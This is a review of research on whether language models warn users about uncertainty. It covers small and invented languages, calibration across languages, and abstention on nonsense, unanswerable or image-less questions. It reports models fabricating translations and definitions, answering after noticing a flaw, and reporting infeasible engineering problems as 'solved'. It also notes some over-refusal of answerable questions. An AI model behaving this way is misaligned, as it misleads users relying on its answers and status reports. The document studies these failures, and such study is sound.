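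A request for clarification can also be unnecessary. *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) scrambled the instructions in translation prompts until people could hardly read them, but left the text and the names of the languages intact. Models sometimes responded with an error message or asked for clarification, but they also frequently produced valid translations, because the remaining text was often enough to identify the task. If a model could have done the task anyway, asking for clarification adds an extra turn for the user without preventing a mistake.

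### Earlier trials in very small languages

Before 2025, researchers had found chatbots inventing words and text in small languages. In *Do All Minority Languages Look the Same to GPT-3?* (2023), Nguyen and Anderson asked GPT-3 about the words for eye, fire, sun, moon and water in 1,419 language varieties. It got none of the five meanings right in 1,272 of them.

When asked which language a word belonged to, GPT-3 claimed in 40 cases that the word did not exist. This answer signals a problem but attributes it to the user's language instead of the model's ignorance. The model also assigned real words to Pig Latin, a children's word game, and Sindarin, one of Tolkien's invented languages. A speaker of a small language would recognise these answers as wrong, but someone looking up an unfamiliar word might not.

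The following year, Chaka (2024), in *Currently Available GenAI-Powered Large Language Models and Low-Resource Languages*, asked seven public chatbots to write a lesson plan in each of isiZulu, Sesotho, Yoruba, Māori and Mi'kmaq, an Indigenous language of eastern Canada. Only one of the 35 requests produced a disclaimer, when Gemini did not write the isiZulu lesson and replied that it was "still learning languages". Another 11 replies were entirely in English, which at least made the failure obvious. In contrast, Perplexity's Sesotho lesson repeated a meaningless passage under one heading after another.

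These requests were in English, so the trial tested writing rather than comprehension. Chaka used machine translation to examine the replies, and Google Translate misidentified the Mi'kmaq lesson as Quechua. The translation tools may therefore have produced some of the nonsense, but they did not produce the repeated Sesotho passages.

Invented text is harder to detect when it contains real words. In ALTLab's *AI* (2024), a linguist examined example sentences that contained Cree words but did not follow Cree grammar. Some used a separate pronoun for the subject where Cree would mark it on the verb. A learner would find several of the nouns in a dictionary and could therefore assume the sentences were correct.

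A later trial suggests that such output can be more useful. In *A protocol for evaluating AI chatbots' capabilities for low-resource language teachers*, Swinehart, Nguyen and Yeh (2025) had 46 language instructors test Microsoft Copilot in 26 languages. The instructors thought it did better in higher-resource languages, but even those teaching languages with extremely few resources generally found its output potentially useful. They knew the languages and could correct its mistakes, whereas their students would depend much more on the chatbot to flag possible mistakes.

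### Extinct words and ancient texts

ChatGPT more often said that it did not recognise a word when asked about obsolete English words. Vitevitch asked it to define 52 of them in an experiment described in the University of Kansas' *Researcher talks nonsense to ChatGPT to understand how it processes language*. It defined 36 correctly. Of the other 16, it said that it did not recognise 11, gave three the meanings of foreign words and invented definitions for two.

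That is a much better record than most of the translation systems had with Dinka, but this task was easier to decline because the question was in English and only one word was unfamiliar. A Dinka sentence may contain a few words that a model recognises, such as a date or a country, and the model can build a fluent translation around them. Gemini did this with a Kanuri sentence about compulsory face masks in Panama, which it translated as a statement about the Panama Papers.

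In *The Bot and the Psalter*, Davis (2025) gave ChatGPT page images from a book of psalms printed in several languages in Genoa in 1516. ChatGPT identified the book and often read the text accurately, but some of its mistakes would have been obvious to anyone looking at the page, even someone who did not know the alphabets.

A specialist may not be able to quickly check a translation of a long passage of ancient Greek. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) tested chat models on two works by the physician Galen. Thirty translations of a work that already had modern translations contained 5 critical errors, while thirty of a work that had never been translated contained 57. The models may have learned from the published translations of the first work. Readers had more need of a warning for the second work, because the models made more errors and there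 was no published translation to compare with the output.

### Invented and undeciphered languages

In an April 2023 trial reported in Language Hat's *teaching chatgpt to speak kleti*, the inventors of the language Kłeti showed ChatGPT a few sentences and then marked its translations into English. It scored 6.5 out of 12. The score measures how well an early ChatGPT could translate after a little teaching, but not whether it would have warned a user about its mistakes.

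Nobody can mark a translation from Linear A, the undeciphered script of ancient Crete, in the same way. Stuff, a South African technology site, describes a self-taught AI engineer who claimed a breakthrough on the script in June 2026. The engineer's reading began with a guess about the origin of one word in a prayer inscription. If a model builds a fluent translation on such a guess, the fluency is not evidence that the guess was right.

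The input may not be in a language at all. Patheos' *ChatGPT Can Interpret Speaking in Tongues?* discusses claims that ChatGPT identified someone's speaking in tongues as ancient Sumerian. Studies of such speech have found that it lacks the patterns of human language. The claims are second-hand, so they are weak evidence of how ChatGPT usually responds. But a user who received that answer would have needed to know something about Sumerian or speaking in tongues to doubt it.

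## How well stated confidence matches correctness across languages

Chat models rarely volunteer a warning, but a user can ask how sure they are. A Swahili speaker who has just read that the bus reaches Morogoro at *saa saba* could ask for the model's confidence from 0 to 100%, and might get the answer "90%". A developer can also calculate a confidence from the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers. Neither figure helps the user much unless about 90% of the answers marked 90% are right. Since 2023, researchers have checked this in a growing number of languages, and most have found that confidence matches correctness less well outside English. They disagree about how much worse the match is, and in some cases the models were too cautious.

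### Expected calibration error

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%. In each bin they compare the average confidence with the share of answers that are right. They then average the differences, giving more weight to fuller bins:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here N is the number of answers, n_b is the number in bin b, acc_b is the share of answers in that bin that are right, and conf_b is the average confidence of all answers in the bin. A perfectly calibrated model scores zero.

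Suppose a model answers 100 questions in each of two languages and states 90% every time. All the answers fall into one bin, so the sum has a single term. In the first language the model gets 85 right, and its ECE is |0.85 − 0.90| = 0.05, or 5 points. In the second it gets 40 right, and its ECE is |0.40 − 0.90| = 0.50, or 50 points. Such repetition is realistic. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé found in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* that Qwen3-32B stated only eight different values across a dataset, and more than half were exactly 95%.

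At 90% stated confidence, both groups of users expect 10 wrong answers in 100, but the first group gets 15 and the second gets 60. If acting on a right answer saves an hour and acting on a wrong one loses three, users would expect to save 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 hours per answer. The first group actually saves 0.85 − 0.45 = 0.4 hours, so acting on the answers is still sensible. The second group loses 1.8 − 0.4 = 1.4 hours per answer and would do better to ignore the model.

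Expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence. A model that states 40% confidence and is right 90% of the time has an ECE of 50 points, the same as one that states 90% and is right 40% of the time. Yet underconfidence leads users to waste time on checks, while overconfidence leads them to act on errors. Pooling languages can also hide miscalibration completely. If a model states 60% confidence in two languages and is right 80% of the time in one and 40% in the other, its pooled ECE is zero when it answers equally often in both. A low ECE also doesn't guarantee that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so many studies report AUROC as well.

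### Confident answers in Hindi and Amharic in 2023

In an early test across languages, Krause, Tufa and colleagues (*Confidently Wrong*, 2023) posed 1,000 trivia questions in each of six languages to a version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI has since retired. A native speaker of each language checked the translated questions, marked the answers and noted whether each sounded confident, expressed uncertainty or admitted ignorance.

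| Language | Answers that sounded confident | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| English | 99% | 83% |
| German | 99% | 78% |
| Dutch | 99% | 74% |
| Spanish | 98% | 70% |
| Hindi | 100% | 13% |
| Amharic | 28% | 0.5% |

The other 72% of the Amharic answers were unintelligible. GPT-3.5 hedged at most 1% of its answers in any language, and none in Hindi or Amharic. It sounded about equally confident in every language, so the mismatch grew as accuracy fell, much as in the worked example. Only one person judged each language, but the 87-point gap in Hindi is too large to be explained by differences between judges.

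### Confidence calculated from probabilities

Later studies mostly use multiple-choice questions and treat the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence. Zhou and colleagues, who found that a model's last layer often gives a poor signal outside English, also compared eight families of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on exam questions in 15 languages. LLaMA3's expected calibration error was 4.6 points in English and averaged 23.1 in the other languages. The gap was much smaller for Qwen3, which its developers trained on text in 119 languages, with an error of 12.1 in English and 13.7 in the others. Olmo3 was poorly calibrated in every language and slightly worse in English, at 28.7 compared with 27.2. For all eight families, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well outside English.

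Averaged over the languages, Aya was badly overconfident, with 76.9% confidence and 48.8% accuracy, while LLaMA3 was somewhat underconfident, with 36.0% confidence and 43.2% accuracy. A model can have a low ECE and still answer poorly. LLaMA3's ECE in Yoruba was only 8.2 points, among its lowest, because its low confidence roughly matched its low accuracy. It got 27.4% of the questions right, where guessing would get 25%.

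Newer and larger models are better calibrated, but the pattern persists. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 decision models, which are trained to choose from a list of options and return a probability for each. Other software acts on these probabilities, for instance by blocking a message that is probably harmful. Decision models aren't chat models, but developers make them from the same kinds of base model. In English, their average confidence was only 0.4 points above their accuracy. In the 13 other languages, accuracy fell by an average of 3.5 points and confidence by 1.8, so the models became more overconfident.

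Such a lag matters when software applies one confidence threshold to every language. For each model, Du and colleagues chose the lowest threshold at which 95% of the accepted English answers were right, then applied it to other languages.

| Language | Change in accuracy from English | Change in confidence from English | Accuracy of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | −1.7 points | −0.9 points | 93.6% |
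| Hindi | −4.8 points | −2.9 points | 91.3% |
| Thai | −5.0 points | −2.4 points | 91.8% |
| Swahili | −7.3 points | −3.9 points | 90.6% |
| Tamil | −7.8 points | −5.0 points | 90.0% |

The filter thus lets through twice as many wrong answers for a Tamil speaker as for an English speaker. The developer can raise the threshold for Tamil until 95% of the accepted answers are right again, but the filter then accepts only 60% of the answers, compared with 85% in English. It rejects so many because confidence also separates right answers from wrong ones less well in Tamil, with an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.90 in English. The loss of accuracy in Tamil also varies greatly with the base model. The eight models made from Qwen3.8 lost 13.6 to 17.8 points, and the other 17 lost 2.9 to 5.7.

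Temperature scaling can easily repair some of the mismatch. It sharpens or flattens all of a model's probabilities by one fitted number, which changes its confidence without changing its answers. With 500 marked examples per language, Du and colleagues reduced the average ECE from 4.1 to 2.9 points. Using one number for all languages works less well. When Zhou and colleagues did this with LLaMA3, its calibration error rose slightly, from 22.4 to 23.4 points.

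Translation quality makes the size of the language gap uncertain. Du and colleagues gave their models two versions of the same test questions, one translated by people and one by a language model. The models did better on the machine translation in all 23 comparisons. On a Tamil reading test, they scored 15.3 points below English with the human translation and 6.2 points below with the machine translation. Machine translations may be easier than real Tamil because they stay closer to the English, in which case tests built from them overstate the models' ability. Human translations can also have faults. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, checked the exam questions that Zhou and colleagues also used and found major defects in up to 10 of 24 questions in Chinese and Hindi, such as fractions that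 had turned into dates. A model that answers a defective question with high confidence will look overconfident if its answer is marked wrong, even when the error is in the question.

Developers also use confidence to decide which questions to pass from a small model to a larger one. Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, tested this in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu with models of up to 4 billion parameters. When they ranked all the questions together by confidence, the share passed on differed by up to 30 points between languages. Passing on the same share of questions in each language removed the difference and barely changed overall accuracy. On hard knowledge and reasoning questions, however, low confidence was barely better than chance at identifying the errors that the larger model would correct (a score of 0.51, where chance is 0.50). *One Confidence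 Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) reports similar inequality between languages and finds that translating the inputs reduces it.

### Confidence in numbers and words

The only confidence that users of a chat model see is the confidence the model states. Zhou and colleagues asked LLaMA3 to rate its confidence from 1 to 9 on two tasks with free-form answers. On factual questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) of these ratings was 26.9 points in English and 41.1 in other languages. On maths problems, it was 12.8 in English and 23.8 in other languages. By this measure, the model's stated confidence is a considerably worse guide to correctness outside English.

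*Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment* (2026) tested models on a different task, judging how difficult texts were to read, and found that they stated too little confidence in some languages. Their average confidence was 0.81 for English texts and 0.77 for others, and this small drop did not depend on whether they were less accurate. Llama 70B was more accurate on a set of French encyclopedia articles than on the English set (0.947 against 0.887), yet more confident about the English ones. On Greek textbooks, where the models did badly, they still rarely rated their confidence below 7 out of 9.

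Many answers express confidence through phrases such as "I think" or "it's definitely". Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, 2025) had three models answer 7,494 exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. They prompted the models to include such a phrase, and human raters classed the phrases in GPT-4o's answers as weak, moderate or strong.

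In English, 11% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, compared with about 19% of its answers overall. In Mandarin, 18% of its strongly worded answers were wrong, compared with about 24% overall. Strong wording was thus a sign of correctness in both languages, but a weaker one in Mandarin. GPT-4o also used strong wording far more often in Mandarin, in 80% of its answers compared with 42% in English. About 14% of all its Mandarin answers were therefore both strongly worded and wrong, compared with about 5% in English.

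In Japanese, 59% of the phrases GPT-4o used to express confidence were weak. Linguists have documented similar habits among human speakers, who hedge more in Japanese and use more emphatic phrases in German and Mandarin. This complicates comparisons between languages, since "I think" in a Japanese answer may express ordinary politeness rather than doubt. The two Llama models in the study were no more accurate when they sounded certain. The smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, got 49% of its strongly worded answers wrong. All five languages studied have plenty of training text, so the results are little help in predicting how a model would word its answers in a language with less, such as Yoruba.

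### Stated confidence in translation

A single confidence score for a whole translation doesn't show which words are likely to be wrong. In *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026) measured confidence word by word. They used translations by Aya23 and Llama3-70B from English into Chinese, Czech, Hindi, Japanese and Russian, in which human annotators had marked the errors. In separate prompts, they asked each model to rate the words in its own translations, without mentioning that the model had written them. The model gave each word a number from 0 to 1 in some prompts and one of six labels, from "very uncertain" to "very certain", in others. They compared these ratings with the probabilities the model had given to the words while translating.

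| Source of the confidence | ECE, Aya23 | ECE, Llama3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Number for each word | 26 points | 24 points |
| Label for each word | 12 points | 9 points |
| Probability of each token | 15 points | 10 points |
| Spread of probability over all possible tokens | 6 points | 5 points |

Labels worked better than numbers, and the models made little use of the precision that numbers offer. Every number was a multiple of 0.1, and 97% of Aya23's were multiples of 0.2. The researchers report that the confidence measures for Llama3-70B were too low, whereas GPT-3.5 was overconfident in Hindi. Only about one token in twenty was wrong in Llama3-70B's translations, which left less room for overconfidence.

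No method was good at finding the errors. The best method for each model had an average F1 score (out of 1) of 0.13 for Aya23 and 0.17 for Llama3-70B, compared with 0.04 and 0.06 for random flagging. A translator who checked only the flagged words would therefore mostly check correct words and still miss errors.

Stated confidence in individual words also correlated only weakly with their probabilities, never above 0.19. Some mismatch is reasonable, because a model choosing between two good synonyms can split its probability between them without risking an error. Even so, low stated confidence is a very poor guide to whether the model gave a word low probability while translating.

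The study covers no low-resource languages because it had no translations with marked errors for them. Users need the warnings most in those languages, and nobody can infer from results in Czech or Japanese how well the method would work in Dinka.

### The language of the question, the answer and the check

A test in Hindi usually puts the question, the answer and the instruction that asks about confidence all in Hindi. Yeom and colleagues varied the language of each separately, using English, French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Hindi. They tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three sets of questions. After each answer, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was correct, and recorded the probability the model gave to "True". They repeated this check in all six languages with the answer unchanged, for a total of 6.2 million checks.

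Because the answer stayed the same, any change in confidence came from the language of the check. Changing that language moved the ECE by up to 4 points. On all three sets of questions, the ECE was lowest with French instructions and highest with Korean or Chinese instructions. Confidence in a single answer could change much more. One correct French answer received a confidence of 1.00 when the check was in English or French and less than 0.001 when it was in Chinese or Hindi. The researchers kept the words "True" and "False" in English throughout, which may have caused part of the difference.

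Four points is small compared with the total error, which averaged 27 to 37 points, but it matters when comparing languages. Researchers may blame the model's weak Hindi for a gap of a few points that came from the wording of the confidence question. The way answers are marked can distort results even more. An automatic judge put the accuracy gap between English and Hindi exam questions at 3.8 points, while comparing the chosen option with the correct one gave a gap of 19.8 points. Any calibration figure based on the judge's marks would have included its mistakes.

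The language in which a model reasons may matter more than any of these. Alfarano, Bacciu and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty from Reasoning*, compared nine methods of estimating uncertainty in 22 languages. When models reasoned in low-resource languages, the estimates were much worse at predicting their errors. Having the models reason in English, with the question still in the original language, closed the gap with high-resource languages. Measures based on probabilities worked better for smaller models, while stated confidence worked better for larger ones. That is encouraging for users of large chat models, who can ask for a confidence score but can't see the probabilities.

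Yeom and colleagues' results partly conflict with this. On two of their three sets of questions, confidence separated right from wrong answers slightly better when the answer was in the language of the question. On trivia, calibration was worst when models answered non-English questions in English. An important difference between the experiments is that Yeom and colleagues' models gave short answers without working through the problem first. Reasoning in English may help even if giving a brief answer in English does not.

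### Whether the words match the model's own confidence

Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches the facts, while faithfulness is how well the wording of an answer matches the model's internal confidence. Researchers often estimate internal confidence by asking the same question many times and counting how often the answers agree. If a model is asked ten times when a bus arrives and answers one o'clock every time, the word "definitely" is faithful, even if the bus arrives at two. If it answers one o'clock six times and three o'clock four times, "definitely" is unfaithful, even if one o'clock is right.

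In 2024, Yona and colleagues tested how faithfully models express their uncertainty by comparing the consistency of a model's answers with how decisive human readers would find the wording. They found that models did this poorly. But a model might use "perhaps" in its own way, for example whenever it is 85% sure, and readers could learn what the word meant if the model always used it that way.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this possibility on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 11 sets of questions. They told the models to hedge when uncertain. For each hedge, they averaged the model's internal confidence over all S sentences that contained it:

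Confidence of a hedge = (1/S) × (conf₁ + conf₂ + … + conf_S)

A sentence's confidence is the share of repeated answers that do not contradict it. If "perhaps" appears in four sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8, its value is 0.85.

The confidence values for hedges were fairly accurate for new sentences from the same set of questions. For GPT-5, they were off by 0.11 on average, but by 0.26 when the new sentences came from a different set. A reader who had learned how much confidence "perhaps" expresses in GPT-5's answers about one subject could not safely assume it expresses the same amount in answers about another.

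Different hedges also had similar values, even though the models' internal confidence ranged widely. Models seemed to rank their hedges consistently across sets of questions, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation between rankings was 0.88 with unhedged sentences included and 0.27 without them. Whether such a model hedges is therefore more informative than which hedge it uses.

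Even with faithful wording, a model would fail to flag some misreadings. If gpt-oss-20b misread the question and tripled Trixie's 12 kittens on every attempt, its answers would all agree, so a faithful answer would contain no hedge. Repeated sampling can reveal a misreading only when the model reads the question differently from one attempt to the next.

### Doubt about the fact and doubt about the question

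A single confidence figure combines two risks. Let r be the chance that the model read the question correctly, and k the chance that it answers correctly if it did. Leaving aside lucky answers to misread questions:

Chance of a right answer = r × k

A model should state 45% confidence in its answer if it is 90% sure it has understood the question and 50% sure of the fact, or if those two figures are reversed. In the first case, the user should look up the answer, and in the second, they should rephrase the question. Expected calibration error (ECE) cannot show whether a model distinguishes these cases, because it compares the combined confidence with whether the answer was marked correct.

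Most of the evidence on calibration concerns this combined figure, and much of it probably reflects doubt about facts. GPT-4o reads German and Mandarin well, so most of its emphatic errors on exam questions likely come from gaps in knowledge or reasoning. The source text in the translation study was English, so the doubtful words mainly reflected difficulty in writing the translation. Even GPT-3.5's Hindi answers involved more than misreading. It answered 19% of the Hindi questions in English, and 44% of those answers were correct, compared with 13% of all its answers to Hindi questions. Those questions may have been easier, but it must have understood many of them.

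Models seem to become overconfident outside English partly because they fail to detect when they have missed details of meaning. Du and colleagues found that accuracy hardly changed outside English when models identified the topic of a text, but fell by 9.8 points when they judged whether one sentence follows from another. Both tasks supply the text, so gaps in factual knowledge are a less likely cause of errors than in trivia. In the group of tasks that includes the second one, accuracy fell by 5.8 points and confidence by only 2.2. Faulty translations may account for some of the errors.

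Kang and colleagues attributed most of the accuracy gap in languages such as Swahili to misreading. Alfarano and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite. Reasoning in English repaired the uncertainty estimates even though the questions stayed in low-resource languages, so they argue that comprehension is "largely intact" and that the trouble lies in generating text. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Kang and colleagues' models already reasoned mostly in English, which removed most of the generation problem and left misreading. Good uncertainty estimates also don't prove good comprehension, since a model that misreads half of its questions would still have excellent estimates if it had low confidence in exactly those.

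Translating the question tests comprehension more directly, though imperfectly. *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability* (2026) reports that translating more of the input fixes more errors of understanding but can also make previously correct answers wrong, especially in low-resource languages.

Researchers could test whether stated confidence reflects comprehension by asking a model for two confidence ratings, one for its reading of the question and one for its answer, and then supplying a correct translation. If the first rating tracks comprehension, it should be low on questions the model gets right only with the translation, and high on questions it gets wrong either way because it lacks the fact. Kang and colleagues' self-reflection test came closest to this design, but it collected only a yes or no about the reading.

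## Questions and inputs that make no sense

Suppose a user asks a chat model, "What torque should I use to tighten clause 14 of my tenancy agreement?" The model has learned every word in this question, but torque applies to bolts, not clauses, so the question has no correct answer. A message in Burushaski presents a different problem, because it means something to its sender and a model that had learned the language could reply to it.

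*Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) observes that tests of abstention usually classify what is wrong with a question, which is the same for every model, and proposes asking why a particular model can't answer. The torque question is defective for every model, while the Burushaski message is a problem only for models that can't read it. Users need to know whether the model can't read the input or the question rests on a mistake, because the next step differs. A translation or a better model would help with the Burushaski message, but only a different question will help with the tenancy agreement.

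*Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) treats answering nonsense as related to misunderstanding a question, although strictly speaking a model can't misunderstand nonsense, because it has no correct reading. According to the paper, a model that answers an unanswerable question has replaced it with another one. For example, it might answer the torque question as if the user had asked how strictly to enforce clause 14. gpt-oss-20b did something similar with the kitten problem when it correctly answered a different problem from the one it was given. Nonsense is easier to study than misunderstanding because researchers know in advance that every nonsense question deserves a warning.

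### Invented concepts in 2023

*Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced UnknownBench, an early test of this kind with three sets of questions. One set had about 2,000 ordinary questions containing invented names for animals, foods, medicines and sports. Another had real questions with one noun replaced by an invented one. The third had questions with false premises. Each set also included answerable questions as controls. A program counted a reply as a refusal if it contained words of abstention, apology or denial.

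| Model | Refused unanswerable questions | Refused answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.1% | 12.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 51.7% | 8.7% |
| Claude 2 | 43.1% | 8.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, chat version | 25.5% | 10.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, base version | 7.4% | 7.1% |

The base version of Llama 2 refused answerable and unanswerable questions equally often, so users could not tell from a refusal whether a question was answerable. After chat training, the model refused unanswerable questions more often than answerable ones, though it also refused a few more answerable questions than before. GPT-4 did best but still answered about a third of the unanswerable questions. Liu and colleagues also found that models rarely hedged unless they refused outright.

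Much newer models can still fail this sort of test. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) used multiple-choice medical questions, including 162 whose correct answer is "I don't know or cannot answer", 100 of which concern an organ that doesn't exist. GPT-6 Sol got 94.6% of the answerable questions right but chose "I don't know" for only 8.6% of the 162. The exam format probably explains part of this, since the prompt didn't warn that some questions might have no answer. In an earlier study, GPT-4o's score on such questions rose from 3.7% to about 50% when the prompt included that warning.

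### BullshitBench

BullshitBench, a 2026 test by Peter Gostev, contains nonsense that is harder to spot because it uses real professional terms in sentences that look legitimate. Its second version has 100 questions about software, finance, law, medicine and physics, written with 13 techniques for producing nonsense. One question is about the "Fiduciary Intensity" of a board resolution, a property that no lawyer measures. Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) grade each reply as clear pushback, partial recognition or accepted nonsense.

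Arena, which ranks chat models, reports scores for 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting. The scores appear to date from early 2026, since they include GPT-5.4 but no GPT-6 model. The share of replies with clear pushback ranged from 2% to 91%.

| Developer | Best result listed | Clear pushback |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5 | 78% |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 (multi-agent) | 67% |
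| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 48% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% |
| Mistral | Mistral Large | 2% |

Model size explains little of this spread. Larger models tend to do better, but DeepSeek V3.2, with 685 billion parameters, is larger than Qwen 3.5, with 397 billion. Newer models are not always better either. Google's score fell from 48% with Gemini 3 Pro to 37% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

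Ashita Orbis' critique *BullshitBench v2* argues that the benchmark confuses noticing nonsense with refusing to engage with it. Gemini 2.0 Flash replied that "Fiduciary Intensity" was not a standard legal term, then defined it and built a scoring scheme around it. All three judges gave this reply zero. A search for phrases such as "not a real concept" found explicit signs that the model had noticed the nonsense in 194 of the 3,242 replies graded as accepting it, or 6%. Giving partial credit for these would barely change the ranking. On a scale from 0 to 2, OpenAI's average would rise from 0.769 to 0.782 and Anthropic's from 1.352 to 1.364. A keyword search can miss subtler signs, but a user could easily miss them too. A lawyer who receives a scoring scheme for "Fiduciary Intensity" will probably conclude that the concept exists.

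Another reason for doubt is that the judges were themselves models, and they disagreed on 30% of the replies. The GPT judge scored OpenAI's models 0.26 points higher than the other two judges did. But the Claude judge scored Anthropic's models slightly lower than the others did, so favouritism doesn't explain Anthropic's lead.

Letting a model reason before it replied did not reliably help. Ashita Orbis compared 25 pairs of configurations that differed only in the amount of reasoning. More reasoning raised the score in 8 pairs and lowered it in 11. It also made Claude models' replies slightly shorter on average and other models' replies longer, and an objection is easier to miss in a longer reply. Gemini 3 Pro opened one reply with "There is zero attributable elasticity" when it did not reason first, but when it did, it called the same question "magnificent" and tried to answer it.

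### Missing facts and reasoning training

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) shows more clearly how reasoning affects abstention, because it compares reasoning models with the models they were built from. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have false premises or answers that nobody knows, and others leave out a necessary fact. For example, a dog owner asks how much of a drug to give at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't state the dog's weight.

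The researchers made maths and science problems unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question. A problem about a family's kittens, for example, would become "How many kittens does the family now have?" They kept the original problems as controls. They counted a reply as abstention if it admitted ignorance, expressed uncertainty or pointed out what was missing.

Two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, abstained on unanswerable questions 24% less, on average, than the models they came from. They also abstained less in maths and science, the focus of their reasoning training. The models often invented the missing facts, and as in Kang and Kim's study, doubts in the reasoning trace did not appear in the final answer. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention rate stayed flat or fell.

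Kirichenko and colleagues also tested versions of the model Tülu 3 from successive stages of training. Abstention mostly improved through the stages that taught the model to follow instructions and match human preferences, then fell after a stage that rewarded answers a program could verify as correct. On questions with missing context, however, abstention had already dropped in the instruction-following stage.

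Reasoning may not make every model abstain less. The results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed, and GPT-6 Sol chose "I don't know" slightly more often with reasoning (8.6%) than without (4.3%), a difference of about seven questions. The two models that abstained less with reasoning are open models from early 2025, and their training may differ from that of current commercial models.

Models may also notice missing information more easily than an unsupported claim that supplies it. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) added unsupported claims to school maths problems. Some supplied a number to calculate with ("Given that Wendi sells each of them for $3"), while others were useless for the calculation ("Given that Wendi was born in Ohio"). Models were less likely to challenge the claims that supplied a number. This isn't always a mistake, since taking the asker's word for a price is normal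 in conversation, according to the study. But the same habit would lead a model to accept a made-up dose or legal deadline whenever that lets it complete a calculation.

### Recognising a problem and acting on it

A model that answers a defective question may have failed to detect the defect, or it may have detected it and answered anyway. Su and Cardie (2026) separated these possibilities in *Knowing but Not Showing*, using 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. For instance, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most of the ten models correctly identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked to answer the same questions, the models almost always did, and even those that asked for clarification most often did so only about 5% of the time. They asked even less often when the prompt included relevant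 Wikipedia passages.

The 60% to 80% figure overstates how much ambiguity the models recognised. Without the passages, several of them also labelled more than half of the clear questions ambiguous, so the figure partly reflects a tendency to say "ambiguous". The instruction to answer directly may also have discouraged requests for clarification. And an ambiguous question, unlike a meaningless one, has several possible meanings, so a guess can be right. Still, these points probably don't explain the whole gap between 60% and 5%.

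Reasoning traces can show whether a model noticed that a question was flawed, without anyone asking the model about it. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) used a judge model to check whether traces mentioned that a problem lacked a necessary premise. Before extra training, the models they tested abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of such problems. Training on problems with missing premises raised the rate for a Qwen3 reasoning model from 21.1% to 63.6%. After this training, the model's traces mentioned the gap in 77.8% of the problems, so in at least 14% the model noticed the gap and still gave an answer.

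A model's internal state partly indicates whether a question is answerable before the model starts writing. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) calculates a score at the last token of the question for whether a model leans towards answering or abstaining. The score predicted what the model would do in 97.6% of cases. It also separated answerable from unanswerable questions much better than chance, but it still pointed towards answering for 27% of the unanswerable ones. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise finds internal signs that reasoning models detect unsolvable problems even when they fail to abstain.

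A low confidence score is a poor substitute for the model saying that a question can't be answered. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) reports that a model's confidence separates right answers from the rest but barely distinguishes wrong answers to answerable questions from answers to unanswerable ones.

A model can say that a problem is impossible and still claim to have solved it. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) tested models on engineering problems about beams that would already have collapsed under the stated conditions. In one experiment, Claude Opus 5 rejected 5 of 20 such problems. In 13 of the other 15, it stated that the design was infeasible but still reported the problem as "solved". Software that read only the status would miss the warning. On a newer set of beams, Opus 5 rejected between 14 and 18 out of 20, so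 these rates depend heavily on the problems.

### Images that were never supplied

A user who asks "Is this rash serious?" may not realise that the photograph failed to upload. Models that accept images often answer anyway. This behaviour is known as a mirage, and *Mirage Probes* (2026) describes the answers as confident and often correct. *MIRAGE* (2026) found that the models' traces describe a picture that would support the chosen answer, in the same terms as real pictures, so a user can't tell from the description whether the model received the image.

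Many of the answers are correct because the model can work them out from the question alone. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) tested five models on questions from ten domains without the images. For 46.1% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, though having five models raises the chance that one will guess right. Supplying the image helped by 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points, depending on the domain. Da Silva and Eicher found the same problem with text, where models answered some questions about articles they had not been given.

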